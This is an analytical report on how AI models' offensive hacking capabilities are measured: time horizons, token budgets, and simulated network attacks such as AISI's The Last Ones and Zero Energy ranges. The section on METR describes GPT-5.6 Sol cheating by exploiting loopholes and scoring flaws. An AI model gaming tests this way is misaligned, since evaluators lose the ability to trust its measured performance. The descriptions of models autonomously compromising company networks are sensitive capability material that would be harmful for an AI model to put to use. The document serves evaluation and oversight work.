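Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens. That is at most about 310,000 tokens per hour of human work, well below the "millions" in AISI's rounded guide to the tokens needed for an hour-long task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. It did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap, so the cap caused its only shortfall on the long tasks.

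AISI estimates uncertainty by randomly resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. For these two models, the upper ends of the resulting ranges were very high.

### Why a perfect score sets no upper limit

A logistic fit estimates a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. If the model has no failures on the longest tasks, the data contain no such point.

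Suppose a model solves all six 12-hour tasks it attempts, and its success curve has *b* = 1. If its 50% horizon were 24 hours, it would have a 73% chance of solving each task and a 15% chance of solving all six. The chance of solving all six would be 92% with a horizon of 240 hours and 99.7% with a horizon of 2,400 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Six successes are therefore evidence against a 24-hour horizon, but they are little help in choosing between 240 and 2,400 hours. Every further increase in the horizon makes the observed results slightly more likely, so an ordinary fit to these six tasks alone would push the estimate to infinity.

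Evaluators avoid this by penalising extreme values of *a* and *b*, which is called regularisation. The fit then gives a finite horizon, but for a model with a perfect record, that horizon depends largely on how strong a penalty the evaluator chose. The choice can matter in practice. METR corrected a regularisation mistake that had affected its published horizons, according to its update log for March 2026.

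Failures on short tasks can also keep the horizon finite. A model may fail a 20-minute puzzle because the puzzle is broken or requires an obscure trick. The logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so that failure also lowers the fitted success rate on long tasks. But the failure doesn't show how success declines beyond 12 hours. AISI likewise notes that the tasks in its own suite are too short to show how sharply the newest models' reliability would drop on longer tasks.

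Six tasks are few even for a lower bound. If they were a random sample of hacking tasks of 8 to 12 hours, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% at the 95% confidence level. Establishing a rate of at least 80% would take 14 tasks without a failure. More attempts at the same six would not help much, because they would reveal little about the model's reliability on other tasks of similar length.

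The token cap makes horizons measurable again because it causes some attempts to fail, but the resulting numbers only compare models at that budget.

### The same horizons with 50 million tokens

In July 2026 AISI estimated time horizons at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. It fitted penalised logistic curves to what it calls "token-censored success rates", which appear to be the values of the scaling curve at each budget.

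The 80% horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models available at the time, AISI gives roughly 2 hours at the smaller budget and 14 hours at the larger.

The frontier figure of 2 hours looks low compared with the May results. With *b* = 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 2 hours would solve about 35% of 8-hour tasks and 23% of 12-hour tasks, but Mythos Preview had solved all six long tasks on every attempt with the same number of tokens. AISI gives the 2-hour and 14-hour figures alongside its chart of fitted trends, so they probably describe the latest point on each trend line. The best single model's horizon could be well above that. Failures on shorter tasks may also have lowered the estimate.

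Fourteen hours is probably longer than any task in the suite. The longest task in May took 12 hours, and AISI's July post does not mention any longer ones. If 12 hours was still the maximum, AISI would have obtained the 14-hour figure by extending the fitted curve past the longest task until it dropped to 80%. With *b* = 1, the curve would still be at 83% for a 12-hour task.

An 80% horizon of 14 hours extends two hours beyond the suite's longest task, and deriving a 50% horizon from it requires extrapolating much further. The 50% horizon would be 37 hours with a slope of *b* = 1, 23 hours with *b* = 2, and 96 hours with *b* = 0.5. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite that ends at 12 hours, the results provide little evidence for choosing among these slopes.

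The rise in time horizon from 40 minutes to 4 hours is therefore the safest evidence of how much the budget matters, because both values are well within the suite's range of task lengths. The horizon grew sixfold when the token budget grew 20-fold. If running out of tokens were the only cause of failure, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, because the tokens a task needs grow no faster than the time it takes a human. Many of the failures at 2.5 million tokens therefore probably had other causes.

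AISI also found that, for models released over the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, a 60% steeper trend means the doubling time is about 63% as long (1/1.6). For example, if horizons doubled every 6 months at the smaller budget, they would double about every 3.8 months at the larger one.

This adjustment does not apply to AISI's 4.7-month estimate because the two calculations cover different models and periods. AISI calculated its estimate in February 2026 from frontier models going back to late 2024, while the 60% comes from comparing two budgets on models from the year before July. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 would therefore not give the doubling time of either group of models.

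The steeper trend fits AISI's other finding that newer models make better use of extra tokens. But the newest models also determine how high the trend line ends, and their horizons at 50 million tokens are the most likely to exceed the length of the suite's longest task. There is good evidence that a larger budget makes progress look faster, although the 60% figure is much less certain.

### Lyptus Research's rerun of failed attempts

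Lyptus Research, a not-for-profit group in Australia, applied METR's method to hacking with a suite drawn from public benchmarks. Its co-founder Sean Peters describes a study with ten professional security practitioners in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists seven benchmarks, ranging from writing single shell commands to exploiting known flaws in real software, and a data set of 291 tasks with completion records and human times.

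With 2 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. Lyptus estimated that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were above both trend lines. GLM-5, the most recent open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models.

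The study grew out of a smaller one that Peters carried out in June 2025. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the smaller study found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models and a doubling time of roughly 5 months. GPT-5.3 Codex appeared about eight months later. At that rate, the horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes by then, not to 3.1 hours.

Much of the difference probably comes from the human completion times. The earlier study anchored its estimates for other capture-the-flag tasks to times from Cybench, which records how long the fastest team in a competition took to solve each task. Such a team is much faster than a typical professional, so the tasks looked short, and so did the models' horizons. In the discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons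 were so far below METR's. The two studies' doubling times are still close, as expected if the earlier study's human times were all too short by a similar factor.

When Lyptus raised the token budget to 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a third-party summary of the study, adds that Lyptus reran only the failed tasks to get the higher figure.

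Rerunning only the failures saves money, but it gives the model a second chance as well as a larger budget. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving a task, whether it gets the smaller budget or 10 million tokens. If the evaluator keeps the successes from the smaller budget and reruns the failures from scratch at 10 million, the recorded success rate is 40% plus 40% of the remaining 60%, or 64%.

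The logistic curve shows how far this could move a horizon. In the extreme case, all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the model, attempts are independent, and the extra tokens have no effect. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is then 1 − (1 − *P*)², which reaches 50% when *P* is about 29%. The measured 50% horizon therefore becomes the length at which a single attempt succeeds 29% of the time, which is 2^(0.88/*b*) times the original horizon.

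The second chance alone would raise 3.1 hours to 5.7 hours if *b* = 1, and to 10.5 hours, exactly the published figure, if *b* = 0.5.

The true effect is likely to be much smaller, because a model that fails a task once often fails it every time. A more realistic case, based on GPT-5's results near its horizon on METR's tasks, is a model that always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest. A second attempt would raise its success rate from 50% to 58%, rather than to 75% as in the extreme case. Extra tokens therefore probably account for most of Lyptus's increase, but 10.5 hours is probably higher than a full set of single runs at 10 million tokens would have given.

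Lyptus could have avoided this problem by rerunning all the tasks at the larger budget, or by continuing each failed run from the point where the smaller budget stopped it. AISI's approach is closer to continuing the runs, since AISI can read the smaller budget's result from the log of the longer run.

| Test | Success level | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Doublings of the horizon per doubling of tokens |
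|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | 4 hours at 50 million | 0.60 |
| AISI, frontier trend | 80% | 2 hours at 2.5 million | 14 hours at 50 million | 0.65 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 0.76 |

The last column puts the gains on a common scale. Lyptus's figure is the highest, possibly in part because the reruns would raise it, but the two groups also used different tasks, models and success levels. In all three results, the horizon grows substantially with the budget, but more slowly than the budget does.

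According to The Decoder, Lyptus took its result as a sign that it was still underestimating the rate of progress. The rerun shows that a 2-million-token limit understated one model's horizon. Lyptus would have had to give older models the larger budget too, and find that they gained less, to show that the limit also understated the rate of progress. AISI's comparison across models provides that evidence.

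### METR's horizons and the 16-hour limit

METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and some cybersecurity, so its time horizons don't measure hacking ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found that AI models' horizons differ greatly between fields. METR's results are still useful here because its task suite reached the same limit as AISI's.

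The tasks in METR's first suite took humans from 1 second to 16 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. The changes came mainly from the different mix of tasks, so changing the suite can change the estimated horizon of the same model.

In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person that long. METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

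METR also checks after each test whether the model had enough tokens. Too small a token budget lowers the measured time horizon. If the suite has too few long tasks, the evaluator does not see enough failures to set an upper limit on the horizon.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were uncertain for a further reason. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, as METR (2026) reported in June. Its normal rule is to count a success obtained by breaking the rules or exploiting a loophole as a failure. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

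- counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours
- discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours

R&D World reports all three values and METR's statement that it considers none of them a robust measurement. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, and they differ only in how METR scored the same runs.

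Counting cheating as failure tends to make the time horizon too short, because the model could sometimes have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting cheating as success tends to make the horizon too long, because finding a flaw in the scoring program may be much easier than completing a 16-hour programming task.

Discarding the attempts removed the evidence METR most needed. R&D World notes that it eliminated the data for several long tasks, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the lost data as coming from some of the most informative tasks. Too few long tasks remained to show where success declines. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The figure is so high because the remaining data could rule out little, and it is not evidence that the model could do such work.

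The usual rule placed GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. Its estimate of 11.3 hours is cautious in that it avoids crediting the model with an ability it may lack. But the rule errs toward an estimate that is too low, which is unsafe for an evaluator who wants to know the most the model might be able to do.

AISI has found cheating in its hacking tests too, and this would affect a time horizon most where a suite has the fewest tasks. If a model cheated on three of AISI's six longest tasks, AISI would have only three left to support any claim about attacks that take a person a full day.

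### Longer tasks in METR's November update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

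Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The article gives a doubling time for task length of roughly 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year. These figures are second-hand and describe research and software work, so they don't measure GPT-6 Astra's time horizon for hacking.

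When a suite's tasks become too easy for new models, the direct remedy is to add longer ones, but calibrating long tasks takes a lot of human time. Timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work, and some of those people may fail. Evaluators therefore rely more on estimates of human time as tasks get longer. Errors in the human times for the longest tasks distort the horizons of the newest models more than those of older ones, so they can also distort the doubling time.

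Models performed worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work, METR had found that performance drops substantially when people judge the quality of the whole result, rather than a program deciding whether it passes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of gap to argue that time horizons overstate what models can do in practice. He writes that benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and that this requirement selects for unusually tidy work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

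The objection applies only partly to hacking, because a model can check the outcome of many steps of an attack itself. But a capture-the-flag task is tidier than a real attack in other ways, since it has a deliberately planted weakness and a definite end. AISI says its puzzles cover only some of the skills real attacks need and do not show how models would fare against defended systems.

AISI's cyber ranges are a better test of long attacks, but AISI had only two of them in May 2026, which was too few to fit a time horizon.

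## The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack at 100 million tokens

In The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines on four subnets. It starts with access to the network and must complete 32 linked steps to gain full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It allows each attempt 100 million tokens, twice its limit for a hacking puzzle.

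AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. In The Last Ones, it arranged them to provide a route to the goal. Its later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

The Last Ones also has no active defenders. The range records suspicious activity, but a model faces no penalty for it. A complete run therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once given access. AISI could not say whether the same model would succeed against a well-defended network.

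### Which models finished

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps and no complete run.

A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. AISI noted that a later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable without any new release. A developer that tests an early checkpoint may therefore underestimate the capabilities of the model it ships.

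The result for Claude Opus 5 also comes from an early checkpoint. Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts, and AISI described its performance as comparable to Mythos Preview and the newer Mythos 5.

AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, together with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the range in one of ten attempts and completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, so a model that could finish The Last Ones would soon be available in a form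 its developer could not monitor or withdraw.

Every complete run used at least 30 million tokens, so none of the models above would have finished under a limit of 10 million, not even the one that finished eight times out of ten. AISI gave the older models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o no more than 10 million tokens per attempt, so those attempts could hardly have shown whether either model could finish.

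### How small differences per step add up

If a model gets one try at each step, with the same independent chance *p* every time, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³². To finish 30% of the time, it needs

*p* = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%.

Completing the attack in 60% of runs requires a 98.4% success rate on each step, and completing it in 80% requires 99.3%. Under this model, going from three complete runs in ten to eight in ten means cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 0.7%, roughly a fivefold reduction.

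The same model predicts how far an average run gets. If the first failure ends the run, the average number of completed steps is

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² = *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*).

We can solve this equation for *p* using a published average, then use *p* to calculate an expected share of complete runs. In the last row of the table, we assume that the average UK AISI and CAISI give for the leading US models is for the two models that finished most often.

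| Model | Average steps | Complete runs expected if all steps were equally hard | Complete runs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

All of these models finished less often than the equation predicts. With ten runs each, any one of the gaps could be chance, but they are all in the same direction. We would expect this if failures cluster at a few hard steps instead of being spread evenly along the chain. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows this clustering. AISI found that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled.

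The assumption of a single try is even less realistic. On AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. If the 32 steps were as hard as those puzzles and allowed one try each, it would complete the whole attack about once in 24,000 runs. The steps must be easier than the puzzles, or the model must be recovering from many of its failures.

Recovery depends on the budget. Suppose each try at a step costs 1 million tokens and succeeds half the time, and the model can try again as often as its budget allows. It then needs 32 successes before the tokens run out:

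- with 50 million tokens, it finishes 3% of the time
- with 64 million, it finishes 55% of the time
- with 100 million, it almost always finishes

A 50% chance of success per try is enough here, whereas the single-try model required more than 99%. The 1 million tokens per step is an invented figure, but it is close to the lowest rate compatible with the tests, since 30 million tokens over 32 steps is about 940,000 per step.

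A second route past an obstacle helps in the same way a second try does. If a model has two independent ways of reaching a machine and each works 80% of the time, it gets there 96% of the time. It may also find a shortcut that lets it skip several steps.

Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect on the arithmetic, because one mistake can ruin several steps. If context compaction drops a password that steps 9, 15 and 24 all require, the model loses all three steps. Runs can also differ from the start. For example, 30% might settle on a sound plan and finish, while the other 70% settle on a bad one and never do. The overall success rate would still be 30%, but a per-step success rate of 96.3% would describe neither group.

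A per-step percentage calculated from complete runs therefore restates the overall rate. Measuring the model's skill at a particular step requires a record of how often it tried that step and what happened each time.

### What partial credit adds

Because the 32 steps are known in advance, evaluators can give credit for an unfinished run. McFadyen and colleagues score each attempt as the share of steps completed. The model receives feedback only on whether it has completed the whole task, so the score does not guide its attack.

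Partial credit let AISI compare models when none of them could finish the attack. It also makes shorter runs useful, since a run of 10 million tokens can show progress even though it cannot reach the end. For several older models, AISI made 10 or 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with the full 100 million, so the scaling curves for those models are based on fewer runs at higher token counts.

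AISI used the average number of steps completed to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older. On the hacking puzzles, the two models were four and five months behind. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the puzzles because it has few ranges.

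Very different sets of runs can have the same average. Ten runs that all stop at step 16 average 16 steps, and so do five runs that complete all 32 steps plus five that complete none. The first set suggests an obstacle the model cannot pass, while the second shows that the model can take over the network. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 were one step apart on average, but only Kimi K3 finished the attack. AISI partly addresses this by charting the best and worst runs at each token budget as well as the average.

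Ranking models by their best run instead of their average can also reverse the order. On Doing Life, another AISI range, Opus 5 got further in its best run than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The best run is the natural measure for a lower bound, but it tends to improve with more attempts, so best runs are comparable only when each model had the same number of attempts.

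### Obstacles that hide later skills

A single obstacle can hide much of a model's ability, as results on the Cooling Tower range show. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT network, but the newer checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

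The first version of Mythos Preview demonstrated no skill with industrial systems, and a later version completed an attack on one. The completion rates don't show whether the later version gained industrial skills or the first version already had them and lacked only what it needed to get past the IT network. An evaluator could test this by starting the first version past the IT network, with the necessary access and passwords.

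Later models did not improve on the Cooling Tower result. When AISI tested Opus 5, no other model had completed the range. Opus 5 captured three of the range's five flags in its best attempts. On average, it completed more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than the older Mythos Preview. A strong result on The Last Ones did not guarantee a strong result on Cooling Tower, and AISI again drew no strong conclusion about attacks on industrial equipment.

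Doing Life is a 23-step attack that resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences. Every machine runs anti-virus software, older and less secure network protocols are switched off, and traffic must carry a cryptographic signature so that an attacker cannot alter it in transit. Opus 5 reached step 22. The previous best attempts, by Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, had reached step 21.

No model had finished Doing Life, so all of them had a completion rate of zero. A model that fails at the third step would have the same rate as one that stops a single step short of the end, but the two results have very different implications for a developer trying to rule out a capability. A slightly better checkpoint, a better scaffold or more tokens might get the second model past its one remaining step, and its completion rate could then rise quickly from zero.

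AISI considers the Doing Life result further evidence that models can follow a planted attack path through a small network with basic security measures, as long as nobody responds to the attack. Completing 22 of 23 steps supports that claim, but not the stronger claim that models can carry such an attack through to its goal.

Irregular's benchmark CyScenarioBench tests models on single tasks, sequences of several steps, and full campaigns with uncertainty and setbacks. A model that passes the single tasks but fails the campaign probably has the hacking skills but struggles to combine them. According to *CyScenarioBench*, models that can write code or analyse a network often fail when they have to put such tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair their own errors.

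Anthropic lists four kinds of failure that appear only in the longer scenarios:

- the model drifts away from the context of its task
- it chooses the wrong branch of an attack
- it plans its way into a dead end
- it does not troubleshoot adequately

On the nine CyScenarioBench challenges that Anthropic ran, Opus 5 succeeded in 33.7% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 47.0%. AISI had judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks, but The Last Ones may have become too easy to show a difference between them. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attacker, so it may also test skills that AISI's ranges do not.

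### How little ten runs settle

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of about 30%, but a model with a quite different true rate could get the same result by chance. An exact 95% interval gives a range for the true rate. At its lower end, three or more successes in ten would occur 2.5% of the time, and at its upper end, three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Complete runs out of ten | Model | Exact 95% interval |
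|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | Kimi K3 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | Mythos Preview (first version), GPT-5.5 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 26% to 88% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 5 | 44% to 97% |

The intervals overlap widely. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, assumes that two models have the same true success rate and gives the chance of a gap at least as unlikely as the observed one. That chance is about 37% for the two versions of Mythos Preview, with three and six successes, and about 7% even for three and eight successes. AISI's description of Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview is therefore reasonable, despite the difference between eight complete runs and six.

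The number of steps completed in each run gives some evidence beyond whether the run passed or failed. Taken alone, Opus 4.6's zero successes are compatible with the same 30% success rate as Mythos Preview's three. But Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22, which makes a real difference more plausible. How much more plausible depends on the spread between runs. The steps within a run can't be counted as 32 separate tests, because an early failure affects all the later steps.

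More runs would narrow the intervals at moderate cost. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of 21% to 40%. AISI calculated that a full run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 100 attempts would cost about $8,500.

Showing that a success rate is low takes even more attempts. After ten attempts with no successes, the interval for the true success rate still extends up to 31%. Lowering the upper end to 5% would take 72 attempts, all failures, costing about $6,100 at the same price. Lowering it to 1% would take 368 failures and about $31,000.

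All of these intervals estimate how often a model would finish The Last Ones if AISI kept repeating the test under the same conditions. Because The Last Ones is only one small company network, they do not estimate how often the model would succeed on such networks in general.

### Whether 100 million tokens was enough

In April, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and that AISI expected more tokens to help. In May, AISI predicted the same for its range tests in general, especially for recent models. In June, McFadyen and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had plateaued within the 100 million tokens, at a high but not perfect average.

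The April and June results come from different checkpoints. The first averaged only 22 of the 32 steps, so most of its runs still had many steps left to complete. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint, which finished more often. More tokens cannot improve the score of a finished run, so a scaling curve on a range of fixed length has to flatten as more runs finish, and the resulting plateau is partly due to the length of the range.

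Only the unfinished runs can show whether the model itself had stopped making progress. In the June finding, the newer checkpoint's slope at the cap was below the team's threshold of 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This means that none of its five runs can have gained a step between 50 million and 100 million tokens. One extra step in one of the five 32-step runs would have raised the average score by 1/160, or about 0.6 percentage points. Over that interval, such a gain would make the slope about 2.1 points per tenfold increase.

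That suggests the unfinished runs were stuck, but there can only have been very few of them. If the five runs finished at the rate AISI reported in May, six in ten, only two were unfinished. With zero advances in two runs, the exact 95% interval for the chance of advancing is 0% to 84%. The June result is a reason to doubt that another 50 million tokens would have helped much, but the sample is far too small to establish that they wouldn't have.

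Two independent attempts by the newer checkpoint, each with a 60% chance of finishing, would give an 84% chance of at least one complete run. An attacker with 200 million tokens would therefore probably do better to start a new run than to continue a stuck one.

The limit mattered for older models. Three of the five in the June data (GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) were still gaining steps at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to a lack of capability. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps is therefore a lower bound, and it may have failed to complete any runs partly because AISI stopped it at the limit.

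AISI expected a higher token limit to help Opus 5 as well, but only two of the model's ten runs on The Last Ones were unfinished. Extra tokens would be more informative on Doing Life, where no run finished and the best stopped one step short of the end.

### AgentCyberRange: more networks, shorter runs

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Fudan University in China, strikes a different balance between the number of networks and the length of a run. It tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total, or about 20 per network, as in The Last Ones. Some of the networks have defences, including honeypots, which are decoys meant to expose an attacker. A separate set of tasks covers 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications.

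AgentCyberRange limits each attempt to 150 or 500 steps and to two hours. A step here is one action by the model, closer to a turn than to one of the 32 stages of The Last Ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, the software benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 250 turns use about 16 million tokens. At that rate, a 150-step run would end at about 10 million tokens, well before any model has finished The Last Ones. A 500-step run would end at about 32 million, near the earliest point at which a model has finished it. The two-hour limit may end a run sooner, since a single long computation could take that long.

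GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best, succeeding on 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks and 16.1% of the web tasks. The first figure is close to GPT-5.5's three complete runs in ten on The Last Ones, but AgentCyberRange's score is a share of many separate targets, not of complete runs. Liu and colleagues describe even the best system as far from a full takeover.

They also gave the systems hints. In the hardest version of the network tasks, the model receives only the address of its entry point, while easier versions add the network's layout and then specific known weaknesses. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 46.3% inside the networks and 33.0% on the web tasks. In both cases, the hints removed about a fifth of the failures, in which the model had missed a target or weakness that it could exploit once it knew where to look. A longer search might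 also have found some of these.

Most failures remained even with hints. Liu and colleagues report that the systems often failed in multi-step attacks, triggered honeypots and gave inconsistent results when they repeated a task. Because the runs were short, it is hard to tell how many of these failures came from the model and how many from the limit on the runs. But the team has published the networks and the test software, so other groups can repeat the attacks with a larger budget. The Last Ones is not public, so only AISI and those it works with can rerun it with a larger budget.

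## Zero Energy, a hardened network attacked for up to two days

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has no planned route, so AISI can't measure a model's progress by counting completed steps, as it can on The Last Ones, which has a planned route of 32 steps. AISI published the first Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. Two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, and more than half of one model's runs lasted over 42 hours.

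### A network with no planned way in

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the US security firm SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the firm also designed and built ranges for AISI's earlier work on multi-step attacks.

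Help Net Security describes three separate Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest has its own administrators, so control of one does not automatically give control of the others. The company's administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the computers.

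The model starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools and can reach the network, but has no login. Its goal is to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this one can be used to log in without the password, so it gives control of the domain's Windows systems. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI gave the models this objective without hints and counted a run as solved only if the model supplied the correct hash.

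AISI knew that The Last Ones had a route to the goal, but it could not be sure that Zero Energy did. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays a second-hand claim that the NCSC's review had found no complete route. Until a model succeeded, a run could have failed because the model was too weak, the budget was too short or the network had no complete route. The first success showed that the network could be solved as AISI ran it, which made other models' failures more informative.

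The lack of a planned route also makes it hard to give partial credit. AISI could check which forests a failed run had entered, but a model that enters two of the three and then reaches a dead end has not necessarily done two-thirds of the work.

### Results for three OpenAI models

| Model | Runs solved | Median run time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
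| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solved run | No solved run |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That cost is based on OpenAI's public prices, according to Diario TI.

All three costs work out to roughly $10 per hour of run time, so GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than GPT-6 Astra because it finished sooner. If the average run cost about as much as the median run, the 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 in total, which is probably far less than AISI spent on five months of building.

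The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI contrasts those five months of building with the five-hour run. The two figures measure different work, since the builders had to secure the whole network and the model needed only one way through it. A time horizon would also require the time a human would need to complete the model's task, which the building time doesn't measure.

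The models spent their runs forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

The range itself may explain part of the change. The Last Ones relied on common weaknesses that a model can exploit with known methods, so a model capable of original research might not have needed to do any there. Comparing models on the same range gives better evidence, and so far that means comparing the Astra models with Sol. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but the Mythos Preview result it cites comes from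 The Last Ones. AISI writes that it expects to test other developers' models.

### What shorter limits would have hidden

GPT-6 Astra completed the range in all 11 of its runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours. Six of the runs took at least that long, so a 24-hour limit would have reduced its score to at most 5 out of 11.

Similar reasoning bounds the times of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs. Their median, 15.4 hours, is the midpoint between the sixth and seventh fastest times. The fastest run took 5.3 hours, so the sixth took at least that long, and the seventh took at most 2 × 15.4 − 5.3 = 25.5 hours. The table gives the number of successes AISI could have recorded under different time limits.

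| Time limit per run | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 runs | GPT-6 Astra, 11 completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0 | 0 to 5 |
| 12 hours | 1 to 6 | 0 to 5 |
| 24 hours | 6 to 12 | 0 to 5 |
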